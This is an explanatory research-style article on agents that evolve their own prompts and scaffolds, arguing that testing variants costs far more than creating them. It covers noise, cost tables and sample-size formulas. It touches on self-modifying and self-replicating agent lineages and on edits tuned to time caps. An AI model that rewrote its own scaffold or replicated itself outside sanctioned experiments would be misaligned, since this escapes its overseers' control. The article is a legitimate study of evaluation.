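# Testing variants, not creating them, as the bottleneck in the evolution of prompts and agent scaffolds

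## How agents evolve their own prompts and scaffolds

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task over many steps, reading files, running commands and using the results to decide what to do next. The model itself only produces text, and ordinary software around it supplies the files, commands and instructions. People usually write that software, but since about 2023 researchers have also built agents that rewrite their own, test the new version and keep it if it does better. Such an agent can write a new version in minutes. Testing whether it is better usually takes much longer, and this delay is the main limit on how fast these agents improve.

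The prompt is the set of instructions that the model reads before it starts. The scaffold is everything around the model that makes it an agent: the prompts, the tools it can call, the memory it keeps between steps, and the control code that determines what runs when. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "scaffold" in this sense and notes that many engineers now say "harness" instead. It represents an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's parameters and Σ is the scaffold. A variant is a copy of the agent with the same θ and a changed Σ. Edits need no retraining, so they are quick to make and easy to undo.

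Such edits can be very small. In *Self-Harness* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent's starting prompt included the line "Start by inspecting the workspace and identifying the smallest relevant edit surface." When the agent ran on MiniMax M2.5, it sometimes explored a dataset at length and then stopped without writing the answer file. So it replaced that line with an instruction to work out which output the task required and to "Create an initial version of that artifact as early as possible". Changing a tool is a slightly larger edit. The first agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) had a file tool that could show or replace only whole files. A later variant gave itself a tool that could show selected lines and replace a selected piece of text.

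### One turn of the loop

Nearly all of these systems go round the same loop, and Self-Harness is a convenient one to follow because its rules are simple.

First the system picks a parent, the version it will change. In Self-Harness this is always the current version, so the versions form a single lineage. Other systems keep an archive of earlier variants and choose a parent from it. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025) chooses the best scorer so far. The Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes chooses weaker variants too, in case one of them leads to a better variant later.

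The agent then reads the records of tasks that the parent failed, groups the failures by cause, and drafts several edits, each aimed at one cause. It writes each edit into the scaffold's code to create a variant to test.

The system then runs the variant on a set of tasks. A task run, which many papers call a "rollout", is one complete attempt by one variant at one task. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, Zhang and colleagues ran each variant twice on each of 64 tasks, for a total of 128 task runs per variant. A variant's pass rate is the share of its runs that succeed.

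Last comes the decision to keep or discard. Self-Harness splits its tasks into two groups. The agent sees its failures on the first group when it drafts edits, and never sees the second. Write Δ₁ and Δ₂ for the change in the number of passes on each group, variant minus parent. The system accepts the variant only if

Δ₁ ≥ 0, Δ₂ ≥ 0, and at least one of the two is above zero.

The system rejects a variant that gains ten passes on one group but loses one on the other, even though the variant's total went up. If it accepts several variants in the same round, it merges their edits and tests the merged version at the start of the next round. After some rounds, the MiniMax agent's pass rate on Terminal-Bench had risen from 42.2% to 53.9%, and the system had kept three edits. One was the reworded instruction above, and another made the agent stop and reconsider after 50 tool messages.

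Creation means proposing a change and writing it, and the time and money this takes are the creation cost. Evaluation means running the variant on tasks and scoring the runs, which has its own evaluation cost. Picking a parent and applying the acceptance rule take almost no time, but both depend on scores from evaluation. The two activities overlap in Self-Harness, where the next round of edits draws on records of failed runs, so part of the testing also serves as diagnosis. *SelfSearch* (2026) separates them more fully. Its agent drafts revisions from the trouble it had while editing itself, without benchmark results, though choosing among the finished agents still requires running them on tasks.

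*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) calls the common pattern "evaluate-and-select" and points out that testing M candidates on N tasks takes M × N task runs. Testing ten candidates on 50 tasks therefore takes 500 complete attempts, each of which may involve dozens of model calls. The system in *Object-Oriented Harness* (2026) reduces the number of runs by testing a candidate only on the cluster of tasks that the edit was meant to help and comparing the result with a stored score. But it still needs some runs, and a pass rate from a small number of runs is partly luck.

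It is hard to tell from a single search how much of a version's score is luck. Robeyns and colleagues scored each version of their agent on the same 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified, where the agent has to fix bugs from real reports. Three successive versions late in the run scored 44%, 27% and 53%. The code changed between versions, so some of that swing may be real. But some is surely chance, because a language model picks its words partly at random and the same agent can pass a borderline problem on one run and fail it on the next. The score that matters is the true pass rate, the average over endless runs, and evaluation noise is the gap that chance creates between it and the measured score.

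At the last step of the loop, noise can lead the system to keep a variant that scored well by chance but is no better than its parent. This is a false adoption. The overall reliability of a test across many variants is measured by selection accuracy, written r, which is the correlation between measured scores and true quality. At r = 1 the scores rank the variants perfectly, and at r = 0 selecting by score is no better than choosing at random.

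### From proof to testing

An agent would not need to test its edits if it could know in advance that they were good. The best-known design for a self-improving machine, the Gödel machine, assumes an agent can know this. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any part of itself, but only after it has proved mathematically that the rewrite is useful, so it needs no trial runs. The program starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, what is known of its environment, and the utility it should maximise. It then searches for a proof that switching to the new code now yields higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code as it is includes continuing the search and perhaps finding something better later, so a rewrite that passes is the best available choice relative to those axioms, not just an improvement on the current code.

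The Gödel machine must skip any rewrite it cannot prove is an improvement. Schmidhuber acknowledged from the start that it would miss some good rewrites even with unlimited computing power, and that a real machine would also miss those whose proofs take too long.

Almost no change to an agent built on a language model can be proved beneficial in advance. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper gives the example of a tool that runs tests. Such a tool should help a coding agent, but one designed for one set-up may confuse the agent in another, and nobody can derive beforehand which will happen. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difficulty to the lack of a usable mathematical model of a complex learning system from which a proof could start. Chance alone would not rule out a proof, since Schmidhuber's utility is already an expected value.

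This seems right, and it also explains why AI's recent success in mathematics does not remove the problem. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with OpenAI's announcement, in September 2026, of a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. By OpenAI's account, about 10,000 agents reached it in 88 hours, and formalising it and checking it by computer took another 17. A computer can check a proof about fluid equations against axioms, but no axioms imply that a model will fix more bugs after reading one sentence than after reading another.

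So later systems test their changes, as some earlier ones did. Schmidhuber's own success-story algorithm, from the 1990s, undid self-modifications that had not improved measured reward. Prompts came first because they are the easiest thing to change. In *Promptbreeder* (2023), by Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, a language model rewords a population of prompts. The system draws two prompts, compares their scores on batches of 100 questions with known answers, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. It rewrites the instructions for rewording the same way. One of its results shows why reading a prompt is no substitute for trying it. On a set of school arithmetic problems, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% with a prompt that was little more than the word "SOLUTION", while a rival method had reached 80.2% with a prompt that began by telling the model to take a deep breath.

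Researchers next let the search change code as well as wording. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) wrote a short program that improves other programs by asking a language model for several candidates and returning the best, then ran that program on itself. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (ADAS), Hu, Lu and Clune (2024) had a "meta agent" write whole new agents in code, test them and store them in an archive that informed the next attempt. On a set of visual puzzles, they tested each agent five times on 20 validation questions to even out the randomness. To save on computing, they used the stronger GPT-4 to design agents and the cheaper GPT-3.5 for the many test runs.

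The meta agent in ADAS never changed, however. Robeyns and colleagues used no separate meta agent. In their system, the best agent so far edits its own codebase, so getting better at coding should also make it better at editing itself. At first their agent could change a file only by overwriting all of it, but it soon built itself tools for smaller edits. Its score on the 50 bug reports rose from 17% to 53% over 15 rounds, though not steadily, as described earlier. The Darwin Gödel Machine followed within weeks. By 2026, according to the short history in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (2026), attention had moved to the scaffold as a whole.

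Wu and colleagues use a statistical certificate in place of proof. Their system adopts a change only when fresh test results support it strongly enough to keep the chance of ever accepting a useless change below a chosen limit. This restores some of the Gödel machine's caution but requires more test runs.

### Effective generation time

Biologists measure the pace of a population by its generation time, the average time between one generation and the next. For self-modifying agents, a better measure is effective generation time, the average clock time between two adopted changes that are real improvements. The time it takes to make a new variant is misleading because most variants don't lead to improvements.

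As a rough example, an agent in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026) needs 0.186 processor hours to write an edit to itself and 2.6 to take a 50-problem coding test.

- Writing one edit: 0.186 hours, or about 11 minutes.
- Writing it and testing it: 0.186 + 2.6 = 2.79 hours.
- Getting one real improvement, if one tested variant in ten is adopted and truly better: 10 × 2.79, or about 28 hours.

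The one-in-ten figure is an assumption chosen only to make the arithmetic easy. The example also treats processor hours as clock hours, as if everything ran one after another. Running the 50 problems in parallel would shorten the wait but would not lower the cost, which is $6.00 for the test and $0.12 for the edit. Still, the effective generation time in this example is 150 times the writing time. If the agent could write its edits instantly, the total would fall only from 28 hours to 26.

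The word "real" in the definition matters too. Suppose the system adopts two variants in every ten and one of the two is a false adoption. Its log then shows a change every 14 hours, while the effective generation time is still 28 hours. Testing less would make logged changes more frequent, but it might not make the agent improve faster. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes the same tension between adopting early, on fresh but thin evidence, and waiting, which allows wider checks but delays the benefit.

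The measure also applies to agents that copy themselves. Evolution needs inheritance, variation and selection. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) reports experiments that produced small models that copy themselves with heritable variation, so they have both inheritance and variation. An agent that copies its scaffold along with itself passes on its edits in the same way. How fast can such a lineage adapt when its surroundings change?

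Lo and Zhao give part of the answer. In their model, members of a lineage choose between two actions, and chance decides in each generation which of the two lets them reproduce. If the first action pays off with probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a share p of its members choose it. A lineage in which the share is f instead loses

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

from its expected logarithmic growth in each generation. With p = 0.7 and f = 0.5 the loss is 0.08, which means a typical growth factor about 8% smaller than it could be. Adaptation time is the number of generations until this loss falls below some threshold. When learning works well enough, agents that generate variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best need fewer generations than lineages that rely on natural selection alone. More variants always help, but less and less: in the most favourable case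 the gain grows with the logarithm of their number, so that going from 10 variants to 100 doubles the gain and multiplies the testing by ten.

These results are measured in generations, so the speed in hours depends on how long each round of variation and testing takes. The match with effective generation time is loose, because a generation in these results need not bring a real improvement. Copying alone does not shorten the round. An agent that can copy itself in a minute may have a thousand descendants by evening, all with the same scaffold and weaknesses. If the lineage needs five successive improvements to get past a new obstacle, they take 55 minutes counting only the time to write the edits, but nearly six days at the effective generation time in the example.

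## What it costs to create a variant and what it costs to test one

The example of 28 hours per improvement used the costs of one small coding test. A complete search can cost far more, and few groups publish what they spent. In the best-documented case, from 2025, the Darwin Gödel Machine took about two weeks and $22,000 to raise one agent's pass rate on SWE-bench Verified from 20% to 50%. Most of the money went to testing.

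### A two-week search

The search began with a deliberately simple agent, which consisted of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a tool for running commands and the whole-file editor mentioned earlier. To create a variant, the system picks a parent and gives a second model, OpenAI's o1, the log of a task that the parent failed. o1 works out what went wrong and writes a bug report describing one general improvement. The parent then makes that change to its own code.

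Zhang and colleagues, who built the system, do not require a variant to beat its parent. Any variant that still runs and can still edit code goes into the archive, where it may become a parent in turn. Its score affects only how often that happens. If α is a variant's measured pass rate and n is the number of working variants already made from it, its weight in the draw is

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n).

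A high score raises the weight and each working child lowers it. A variant that passes half its tasks and has nine working children gets a weight of 0.050, while one that passes only 20% and has no children yet gets 0.047. So the search returns to weak variants once the strong ones have produced several working children.

This seems to have helped. Two of the best variant's ancestors scored worse than their own parents. When the search always changed the latest working variant, it reached only 23%. When it always chose the top scorer, as Robeyns and colleagues do, it reached 39.7%. Keeping the archive but having the original agent write every edit gave 39.0%. Each of these figures comes from a single run, though, so chance may account for some of the gap. The only repeated searches used Polyglot, a cheaper benchmark of 225 programming exercises in six languages. Three of them ended at 40.7%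 on average, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points.

Every variant needs a score before the system can compare it with the others, but SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, so Zhang and colleagues test in stages. A new variant first attempts 10 tasks, which show whether it can still edit code. If it can, it attempts 50 more. Only a variant that passes over 40% of those 60 tasks and ranks in the archive's top two goes on to another 140, for 200 in total. The first stage avoids much wasted testing, because self-edits left only 41 of the main run's 80 variants able to edit code.

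Running 60 tasks cost about $350, or $5.83 a task, so testing the 41 working variants on 60 tasks each cost about $14,350, roughly two-thirds of the total. The remaining $7,650 covered the short tests of broken variants, the extensions to 200 tasks at $817 each, and all the diagnosing and writing. In two of the comparison runs, only 26 of the 80 variants could still edit code. Testing those 26 at the same rate would cost $9,100 out of a total of about $10,000, leaving about $11 per variant for everything else. These are rounded estimates, and better variants tend to cost more to run, but writing is unlikely to have been a large part of the cost.

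The run averaged $275 and 4.2 hours per variant. Because the system worked on two variants at a time, each took about 8.4 hours from start to finish. Without the stages, testing all 80 variants on 200 tasks would have cost about $93,000.

### What one edit costs

The figures reported for the Darwin Gödel Machine combine writing and testing. *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (SIFT), the source of the costs in the 28-hour example, reports them separately for a later system built on the same code, in which GPT-5-mini writes the edits and o3-mini attempts 50 Polyglot tasks.

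| Step | Money | Processor time |
|---|---|---|
| Writing one edit | $0.12 | 11 minutes |
| Running one test task, on average | $0.12 | 3 minutes |
| Running all 50 test tasks | $6.00 | 2.6 hours |
| Asking a judge model to compare two variants | $0.044 | 15 seconds |

SIFT uses a judge to decide which variants to test first. Excluding the judge, making editing free and instant would save just under 7% of the processor time and 2% of the money spent per variant. Halving the processor time and money spent on each task run would save nearly half of both.

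An edit costs as much money as one test task and about 3.6 times as much processor time. So testing isn't expensive here because the tasks are slow. It is expensive because there are 50 of them. If writing an edit costs c and running one task costs e, a variant tested on N tasks costs

c + N × e,

and testing becomes the larger part as soon as N exceeds c/e. With SIFT's figures that happens at the second task if the budget is money and at the fourth if it is processor time. Even the Darwin Gödel Machine's 10-task check, which shows little more than whether the agent still works, would cost more than the edit.

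Prompt variants are much easier to create than code variants. A model can reword a prompt in one call, which takes seconds. To change its own code, an agent has to read the files, find where the change belongs, write it and check that the program still runs. This is a coding task like those in the test, and it takes many model calls.

Edits may have become quicker since. In RSI-Bench's *Design an Agent Harness for Terminal Tasks*, a public exercise, an agent rewrites a scaffold for Terminal-Bench tasks, and the logs record the time and money spent up to each version. Late in the longest log, the agent produced 11 versions in 57 minutes and tested each on a single task lasting up to four minutes. Writing a version therefore took at most about five minutes on average, and probably less.

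Testing a scaffold costs more than writing one, even when the tasks are short questions. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) searched for scaffolds that answer problems from a school mathematics competition. To score a scaffold once, they ran it three times on each of 30 questions, with up to ten model calls per attempt, for a maximum of 900 calls. They report that testing a scaffold usually costs $1 to $10, depending on the model, and call the cost of designing one "almost negligible" by comparison. They estimate that a typical ADAS search costs about $300 for roughly 50 scaffolds.

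Most of the model calls happen in tests, so running the tests on a cheaper model than the one that writes the edits can save money. For Polyglot, Zhang and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write the edits and o3-mini to run the tests. Testing on sixty tasks then cost $5, a seventieth of the price on SWE-bench, though the Polyglot exercises are also simpler and mostly involve a single file.

The search may find edits that help only the cheap model. On the full Polyglot benchmark, the best variant from that search raised o3-mini from 14.2% to 30.7%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the same edits raised the pass rate only from 35.6% to 36.8%, a difference of two or three exercises. The best variant from the SWE-bench search, which used more expensive tests, transferred better. It raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 19.0% to 59.5% on 200 tasks, although the search had never used that model. Zhang and colleagues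 read both results as evidence that the improvements generalise. That seems generous for the Polyglot variant, at least across models. We can't tell from two searches whether the cheap test model caused the weaker transfer, since the benchmarks differ too.

### Money, computing and clock time

A test uses up money, computing and hours on the clock, and the three do not move together. Two complete SIFT runs show how far apart they can be. One tested its variants with Qwen3-30B, a small open model. It made 30 variants for $34 and used 224 processor hours. The other tested with o3-mini, made 20 variants for $87 and used 59 processor hours. Per variant, the o3-mini run cost nearly four times as much money and less than half the processor time. (Processor hours here cover the machines on which the agents work. The chips that run the model show up in the provider's bill.)

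The two runs took 6.7 and 2.1 hours of wall-clock time. Each used roughly 30 processor hours per hour because many tasks ran in parallel. This shortens the effective generation time but doesn't reduce the cost.

Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks on new models, completed all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified in 62 to 73 minutes on one 32-core machine, using models from early 2025. Another team had needed several days for 300 SWE-bench tasks, and several hours after spreading them over 32 machines. Each task needs its own copy of an old software project with the right supporting programs. Epoch AI was faster partly because it prepared these copies in advance and shrank them to a sixth of their former size.

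The Darwin Gödel Machine's eight hours per variant looks very slow compared with an hour for 500 tasks. The model provider's rate limits are a likely reason. Epoch AI's runs consumed about two million tokens (word fragments) a minute, which was possible only because it had unusually high limits. Zhang and colleagues cited Claude's limits as one reason for switching to o3-mini on Polyglot. Some of the two weeks was probably spent waiting, which more money or a better contract could have prevented.

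Some waiting cannot be removed this way. An agent's steps depend on each other, because it has to see the result of one command before choosing the next, so extra machines can't split a single task. With P tasks running at once,

clock time ≥ the larger of (total task time ÷ P) and (time of the longest task).

Suppose a test has 49 tasks that take three minutes each and one that takes 30. Running them one after another takes 177 minutes. Running six at a time can cut that to 30 minutes, but adding more machines can't cut it further because the longest task alone takes 30 minutes.

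Researchers often lower this floor by cutting tasks off. SIFT stopped every Terminal-Bench task after 30 minutes at most, and RSI-Bench allows only four minutes. These caps make testing quick, but they change which edits score well. Many of the edits in the RSI-Bench logs would be little use to an agent with a whole day to work, because they are meant to help it finish before the deadline, such as by forcing it to write its output file once 60% of the time has passed.

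Longer tasks increase the minimum time needed to test a variant. In the machine-learning competitions that Gideoni and colleagues used for another experiment, each attempt gets 24 hours. A scaffold for such competitions could take a day to score, however many machines were free. At that rate, five improvements in a row would take at least five days, even if every edit worked the first time.

Ordinary coding tasks also seem to be getting longer, at least in the number of tokens the model processes. Epoch AI's early-2025 runs used 0.2 to 0.3 million tokens per task. A 2026 rerun of the Darwin Gödel Machine on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, used about 3.6 million. The comparison is rough because Epoch AI stopped each task at 0.3 million tokens and the rerun's total includes tokens used to write edits.

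That rerun is also the best evidence on which of the budgets is easing. Ren and colleagues ran it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a cheap 2026 model, as a comparison for their own method, which avoids task runs. The rerun made about 25 variants, used 810 task runs, and raised the pass rate on a 60-task subset from 60% to 87%. It cost $45 and took 43 hours. Each variant got about 32 task runs, close to the 36 or more in the original search, so the two searches' costs per variant can be roughly compared.

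| Search | Variants | Task runs per variant | Clock time per variant | Money per variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2025 | 80 | 36 or more | 4.2 hours | $275 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, 2026 rerun | about 25 | about 32 | 1.7 hours | $1.80 |
| SIFT with Qwen3-30B | 30 | up to 54 | 13 minutes | $1.14 |
| SIFT with o3-mini | 20 | up to 54 | 6 minutes | $4.34 |
| RSI-Bench, 15-version log | 15 | mostly 10 | 34 minutes | $2.16 |
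| RSI-Bench, 62-version log | 62 | mostly 1 to 4 | 11 minutes | $3.84 |

Between the original search and the rerun, the cost per variant fell about 150-fold and the wall-clock time 2.4-fold. The model, the tasks and probably the number of parallel runs all changed, so neither number measures a trend. But the gap between them is too large for these changes to explain. Cost also differed much more than time in a second rerun with another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, which cost $125, nearly three times as much as the first rerun, and took only 12% longer.

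Clock time can also fall, though better organisation reduces it more than lower prices do. In the same comparison, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, a later system that keeps writing variants while tests are running, completed 800 task runs in under 16 hours.

Lower model prices also leave the split in spending between writing and testing variants about the same, because both consist of model calls. A group with a fixed budget can test more variants, or test each one on more tasks, but it will still spend most of its budget on tests.

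The RSI-Bench logs show what an agent may do when it has to divide its time between creating versions and testing them. In the 62-version log, the agent ran its full set of 10 practice tasks on only seven versions and tried the rest on one to four tasks. It spent 11 hours and $238, and the scaffold it submitted solved 6 of 20 hidden tasks, the same number as the one it started from. In the 15-version log, the agent ran the full set on most versions, spent under nine hours and $32, and submitted a scaffold that solved 8 of 20. A difference of two tasks is too small to show that fuller testing was the better policy, but making four times as many versions did not lead to a higher score.

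### Where checking is cheap

In some searches, though, creating a variant takes more computation than testing it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, evolves computer programs much as the Darwin Gödel Machine evolves agents, but many of its programs look for mathematical objects. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes trying it on 67 problems. In one example, the goal is to find a network of 50 points with as many links as possible and no loops of three or four links. A computer can check such a network almost instantly, while asking a language model for a new idea takes far more computation.

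To get more from each idea, the researchers therefore had the model write a program that searches for good networks instead of one that builds a single network. The system runs the program for a fixed time, say 100 seconds, in which it may check millions of candidates. The program's score is the score of the best network it finds. Testing then takes 100 seconds, possibly longer than the model needed to write the program, but the researchers chose to spend that time because running the search took few resources. They could cut it to ten seconds and still have a valid score for whatever the program found.

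Gideoni and colleagues searched for mathematical bounds under similar conditions, with a budget of $20 in model calls per problem and up to five minutes for each program to run on their own processors. With that budget, ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, produced 500 to 800 programs at three or four cents each. The time per problem depended on how much each program built on earlier ones. ShinkaEvolve, which works step by step, took about ten hours, while simpler methods that request many programs at once took one to three.

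Working on many variants at once can increase the total number of model calls, however. Georgiev and colleagues ran AlphaEvolve on one problem with 2, 5, 10 and 20 parallel threads, each using the model to generate new programs. With 20 threads it beat the best known result much sooner than with 2, but needed more calls in total. The threads share their best programs, but a program can't build on others that are being written at the same moment, which probably explains the extra calls. Splitting the 50 tasks of a single test between machines doesn't add calls.

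When writing variants is the main expense, using a cheaper model to write them can save money. Georgiev and colleagues compared a strong model on the same problem with one that cost about a fifteenth as much per input token and a thirtieth as much per output token. The cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but still cost much less overall, and it beat the best published bound for a few dollars. On a harder problem, however, it never found the most elaborate constructions. A cheaper model would save little in a search over agents, because on SIFT's figures even a free model for writing variants would cut the total cost by only 2%.

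These mathematical searches have two advantages that a search over agents lacks. Their tests make no model calls, so the cost of checking doesn't depend on the price of a model. Their checks are also exact, because a network either contains a forbidden loop or it doesn't. Repeating a check gives the same answer, whereas an agent's measured pass rate usually shifts from one round of runs to the next.

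## How many task runs it takes to see a real improvement

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) measures how much a coding agent's pass rate varies between identical rounds of testing. The study combined three models, two scaffolds and two settings of the models' randomness into 12 configurations. Each configuration attempted all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified ten times, for a total of 60,000 task runs. Within a configuration, the best round beat the worst by between 2.2 and 6.0 percentage points. One agent, the Devstral-2 model in a minimal scaffold, had scores ranging from 60.6% to 66.6%.

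Single edits often add no more than that. The three edits that Self-Harness kept for the MiniMax agent came with a gain of 11.7 points, or about four each. Swings of this size can hide a four-point gain, even though these rounds had 500 tasks, ten times as many as SIFT uses to test a variant. More runs will usually reveal the gain, but the number needed depends on the source of the noise.

### Where the noise comes from

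Much of the variation comes from randomness in how the model picks each token. A setting called the temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely one. The agent works from its own earlier words and the results of its commands, so a small early difference affects everything after it. With DeepSWE-preview, one of the three models, two runs at the usual temperature typically diverged at the fifth token.

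Bjarnason and colleagues traced one such split. The task was to let programmers loop directly over Paginator, a class in the web framework Django. Two runs of the Qwen3-32B model matched for 93 tokens, then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". One run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, found the right place and passed.

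Both runs used a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token. Runs at this setting can still differ because the rounding in the model's arithmetic depends on things like which other requests the server is handling, and a rounding error can change which of two nearly equally probable tokens the model picks. The standard deviation across ten rounds was 1.0 to 1.8 points at zero and 0.7 to 1.5 at the recommended temperatures. Ten rounds are too few to show that zero makes scores noisier, but it clearly did not make them more consistent. DeepSWE-preview also scored lower at zero, by 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other.

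Bjarnason and colleagues expect the problem to grow as tasks get longer, because small differences have more steps in which to spread. That may be right, but pass-or-fail scoring limits how noisy a task can be. Noise is highest when the agent passes a task half the time, and a very long task that it nearly always fails adds almost none.

The pass rate also depends on which tasks are chosen. Another equally fair set of 50 bug reports might include a few more easy ones and give a higher pass rate. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls this data noise and points out that rerunning the same tasks never reveals it. Someone can ignore it if they only want the best agent for those exact 50 tasks, but not if they want an agent that is better at fixing bugs in general.

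The computers that run the test also add variation, mostly through limits on time and memory. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarks as Software* that more than half of all failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ended because time ran out. Anything that slows an agent down can therefore turn a pass into a failure. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) found from their logs that agents were slowed by a model provider that responded slowly under load, and by several tasks sharing one machine's network connection, which delayed the downloads that nearly every task needs.

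Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 under six resource settings for *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), from strict enforcement of each task's limits to no limits. The loosest setting scored about 6 points higher than the strictest. Gupta and colleagues removed the limits on both memory and time and reported a usual gain of 5 to 10 points, though it ranged from under 1 point for Claude Sonnet 4.0 to 12 for GPT-5.2. Limits can also distort comparisons between scaffolds. Buchanan and colleagues found a gap of about 20 points between two scaffolds using GPT-5.4, and most of it closed when they allowed 32 times as much time.

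Extra runs do not average this kind of noise away. If the parent ran overnight on a quiet server and the variant ran at midday on a busy one, a thousand more midday runs will give a more precise estimate that is still biased by the difference in server load. Running both at the same time on the same machines avoids most of the problem. A search that compares each variant with a stored score, as the one in *Object-Oriented Harness* does, does not have this safeguard. Stored scores can also go out of date. Buchanan and colleagues found 12 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 that had changed since release because they relied on outside software or websites.

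Generous limits also help. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers followed Anthropic's method of running the tasks with loose limits, then choosing limits high enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has eight hours, and the leading models rarely run out of time. This can slow a search, because one slow task can now delay a test by up to eight hours.

### The error in one pass rate

If a variant's true pass rate is p and it attempts n tasks once each, the standard error of its measured pass rate is

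√(p(1 − p)/n).

The standard error is the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. For a variant that truly passes 40% of tasks, a test on 50 tasks has a standard error of √(0.4 × 0.6/50) = 0.069, or about 7 points. About 95% of measurements fall within two standard errors of the truth, so this variant could easily score anywhere from 26% to 54%. Testing it on 200 tasks would halve the error to 3.5 points.

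Robeyns and colleagues recorded successive scores of 44%, 27% and 53% on 50 problems. The formula gives a standard error of 9 to 10 points for the difference between two such scores. The 17-point fall could well be chance. The 26-point rise is nearly three standard errors, so at least part of it probably came from the change in the code.

As Miller explains in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), this calculation treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger pool, so it covers the choice of tasks as well as the model's randomness. It therefore estimates more noise than Bjarnason and colleagues saw when they repeated the same 500 tasks. For an agent that passes 34% of them, the formula gives 2.1 points, while the ten rounds varied by 1.5. Some tasks were so easy or so hard that the agent got the same result nearly every time, so they hardly changed the score between rounds.

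The formula can also underestimate the noise, because it assumes that the tasks are unrelated. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the true standard error was three times as large as the one that ignores this grouping. Many SWE-bench tasks come from the same few software projects, so 500 of them may give somewhat less information than 500 unrelated tasks.

### Telling a variant from its parent

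A search can often do without a variant's exact pass rate, as long as it can tell whether the variant beats its parent. Suppose the parent's true pass rate is 40% and the variant's is 45%. By the usual standard in research, a test should detect a real difference of this size 80% of the time, which is its power, and should report a difference where none exists only 5% of the time, which is its significance level. If the two agents work on separate tasks, each of them needs

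n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

task runs, where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal curve that go with 5% and 80%. Here that is 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2475)/0.0025, or about 1,530 runs each and 3,060 in total.

Giving both agents the same tasks lowers the number considerably. Both tend to pass the easy tasks and fail the hard ones, and those shared results cancel out when one score is subtracted from the other. What remains is the tasks on which the two disagree. If they disagree on a share d of tasks and the true difference is δ, the number of pairs needed is

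n = 7.85 × (d − δ²)/δ².

If the outcomes differ on a fifth of tasks, with the variant alone passing 12.5% and the parent alone passing 7.5%, then n = 7.85 × (0.2 − 0.0025)/0.0025, or about 620 pairs. That is 1,240 task runs in total, well under half the number needed when the variant and parent run on separate tasks.

The number needed rises steeply as the gain shrinks, because the formula divides by the square of the gain. The last column of this table keeps the assumption that outcomes differ on a fifth of tasks.

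| True gain over a parent at 40% | Runs for each agent, separate tasks | Pairs of runs, same tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 | 150 |
| 5 points | 1,530 | 620 |
| 3 points | 4,200 | 1,700 |
| 2 points | 9,500 | 3,900 |

It is realistic to assume that two variants get different results on about a fifth of tasks, since even an unchanged agent's results can vary that much between rounds. A standard deviation of 1.5 points over 500 tasks, the middle value that Bjarnason and colleagues found, implies that two rounds by the same agent gave opposite results on about 22% of tasks. The total score may barely move even when many individual results change. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents*, Yang and Xu (2026) put an unchanged agent through 51 tasks with a simulated robot arm three times. It passed 30, 30 and 31 of them, yet 20 tasks changed outcome between rounds. Wang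 compared many pairs of language models and found that the variance of the difference on a single task is usually close to p(1 − p), which in this example would mean about 750 pairs. The estimate of 620 is therefore reasonable, if slightly low.

Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many full rounds of their own 500-task benchmark it takes to detect an improvement. With typical noise, it takes two rounds per agent to detect a gain of 5 points, nine rounds for 2 points and 36 rounds, or 18,000 task runs, for 1 point.

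A search could use a looser standard than a research paper. A one-sided test, which checks only whether the variant is better and not whether it is worse, needs about 490 pairs. But 50 tasks are too few under any standard. With 50 pairs, a threshold low enough to catch four out of five real gains of 5 points also accepts about half of all useless variants. These figures are for a single comparison, so they leave out the bias that comes from testing many variants and keeping the luckiest.

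### Repeating a task or adding a new one

Few benchmarks have 620 tasks. SWE-bench Verified has 500, Polyglot has 225 and Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89, so a search that needs 620 pairs has to run some tasks more than once. Repeating a task improves the estimate of how often the agent passes it, but gives no information about any other task.

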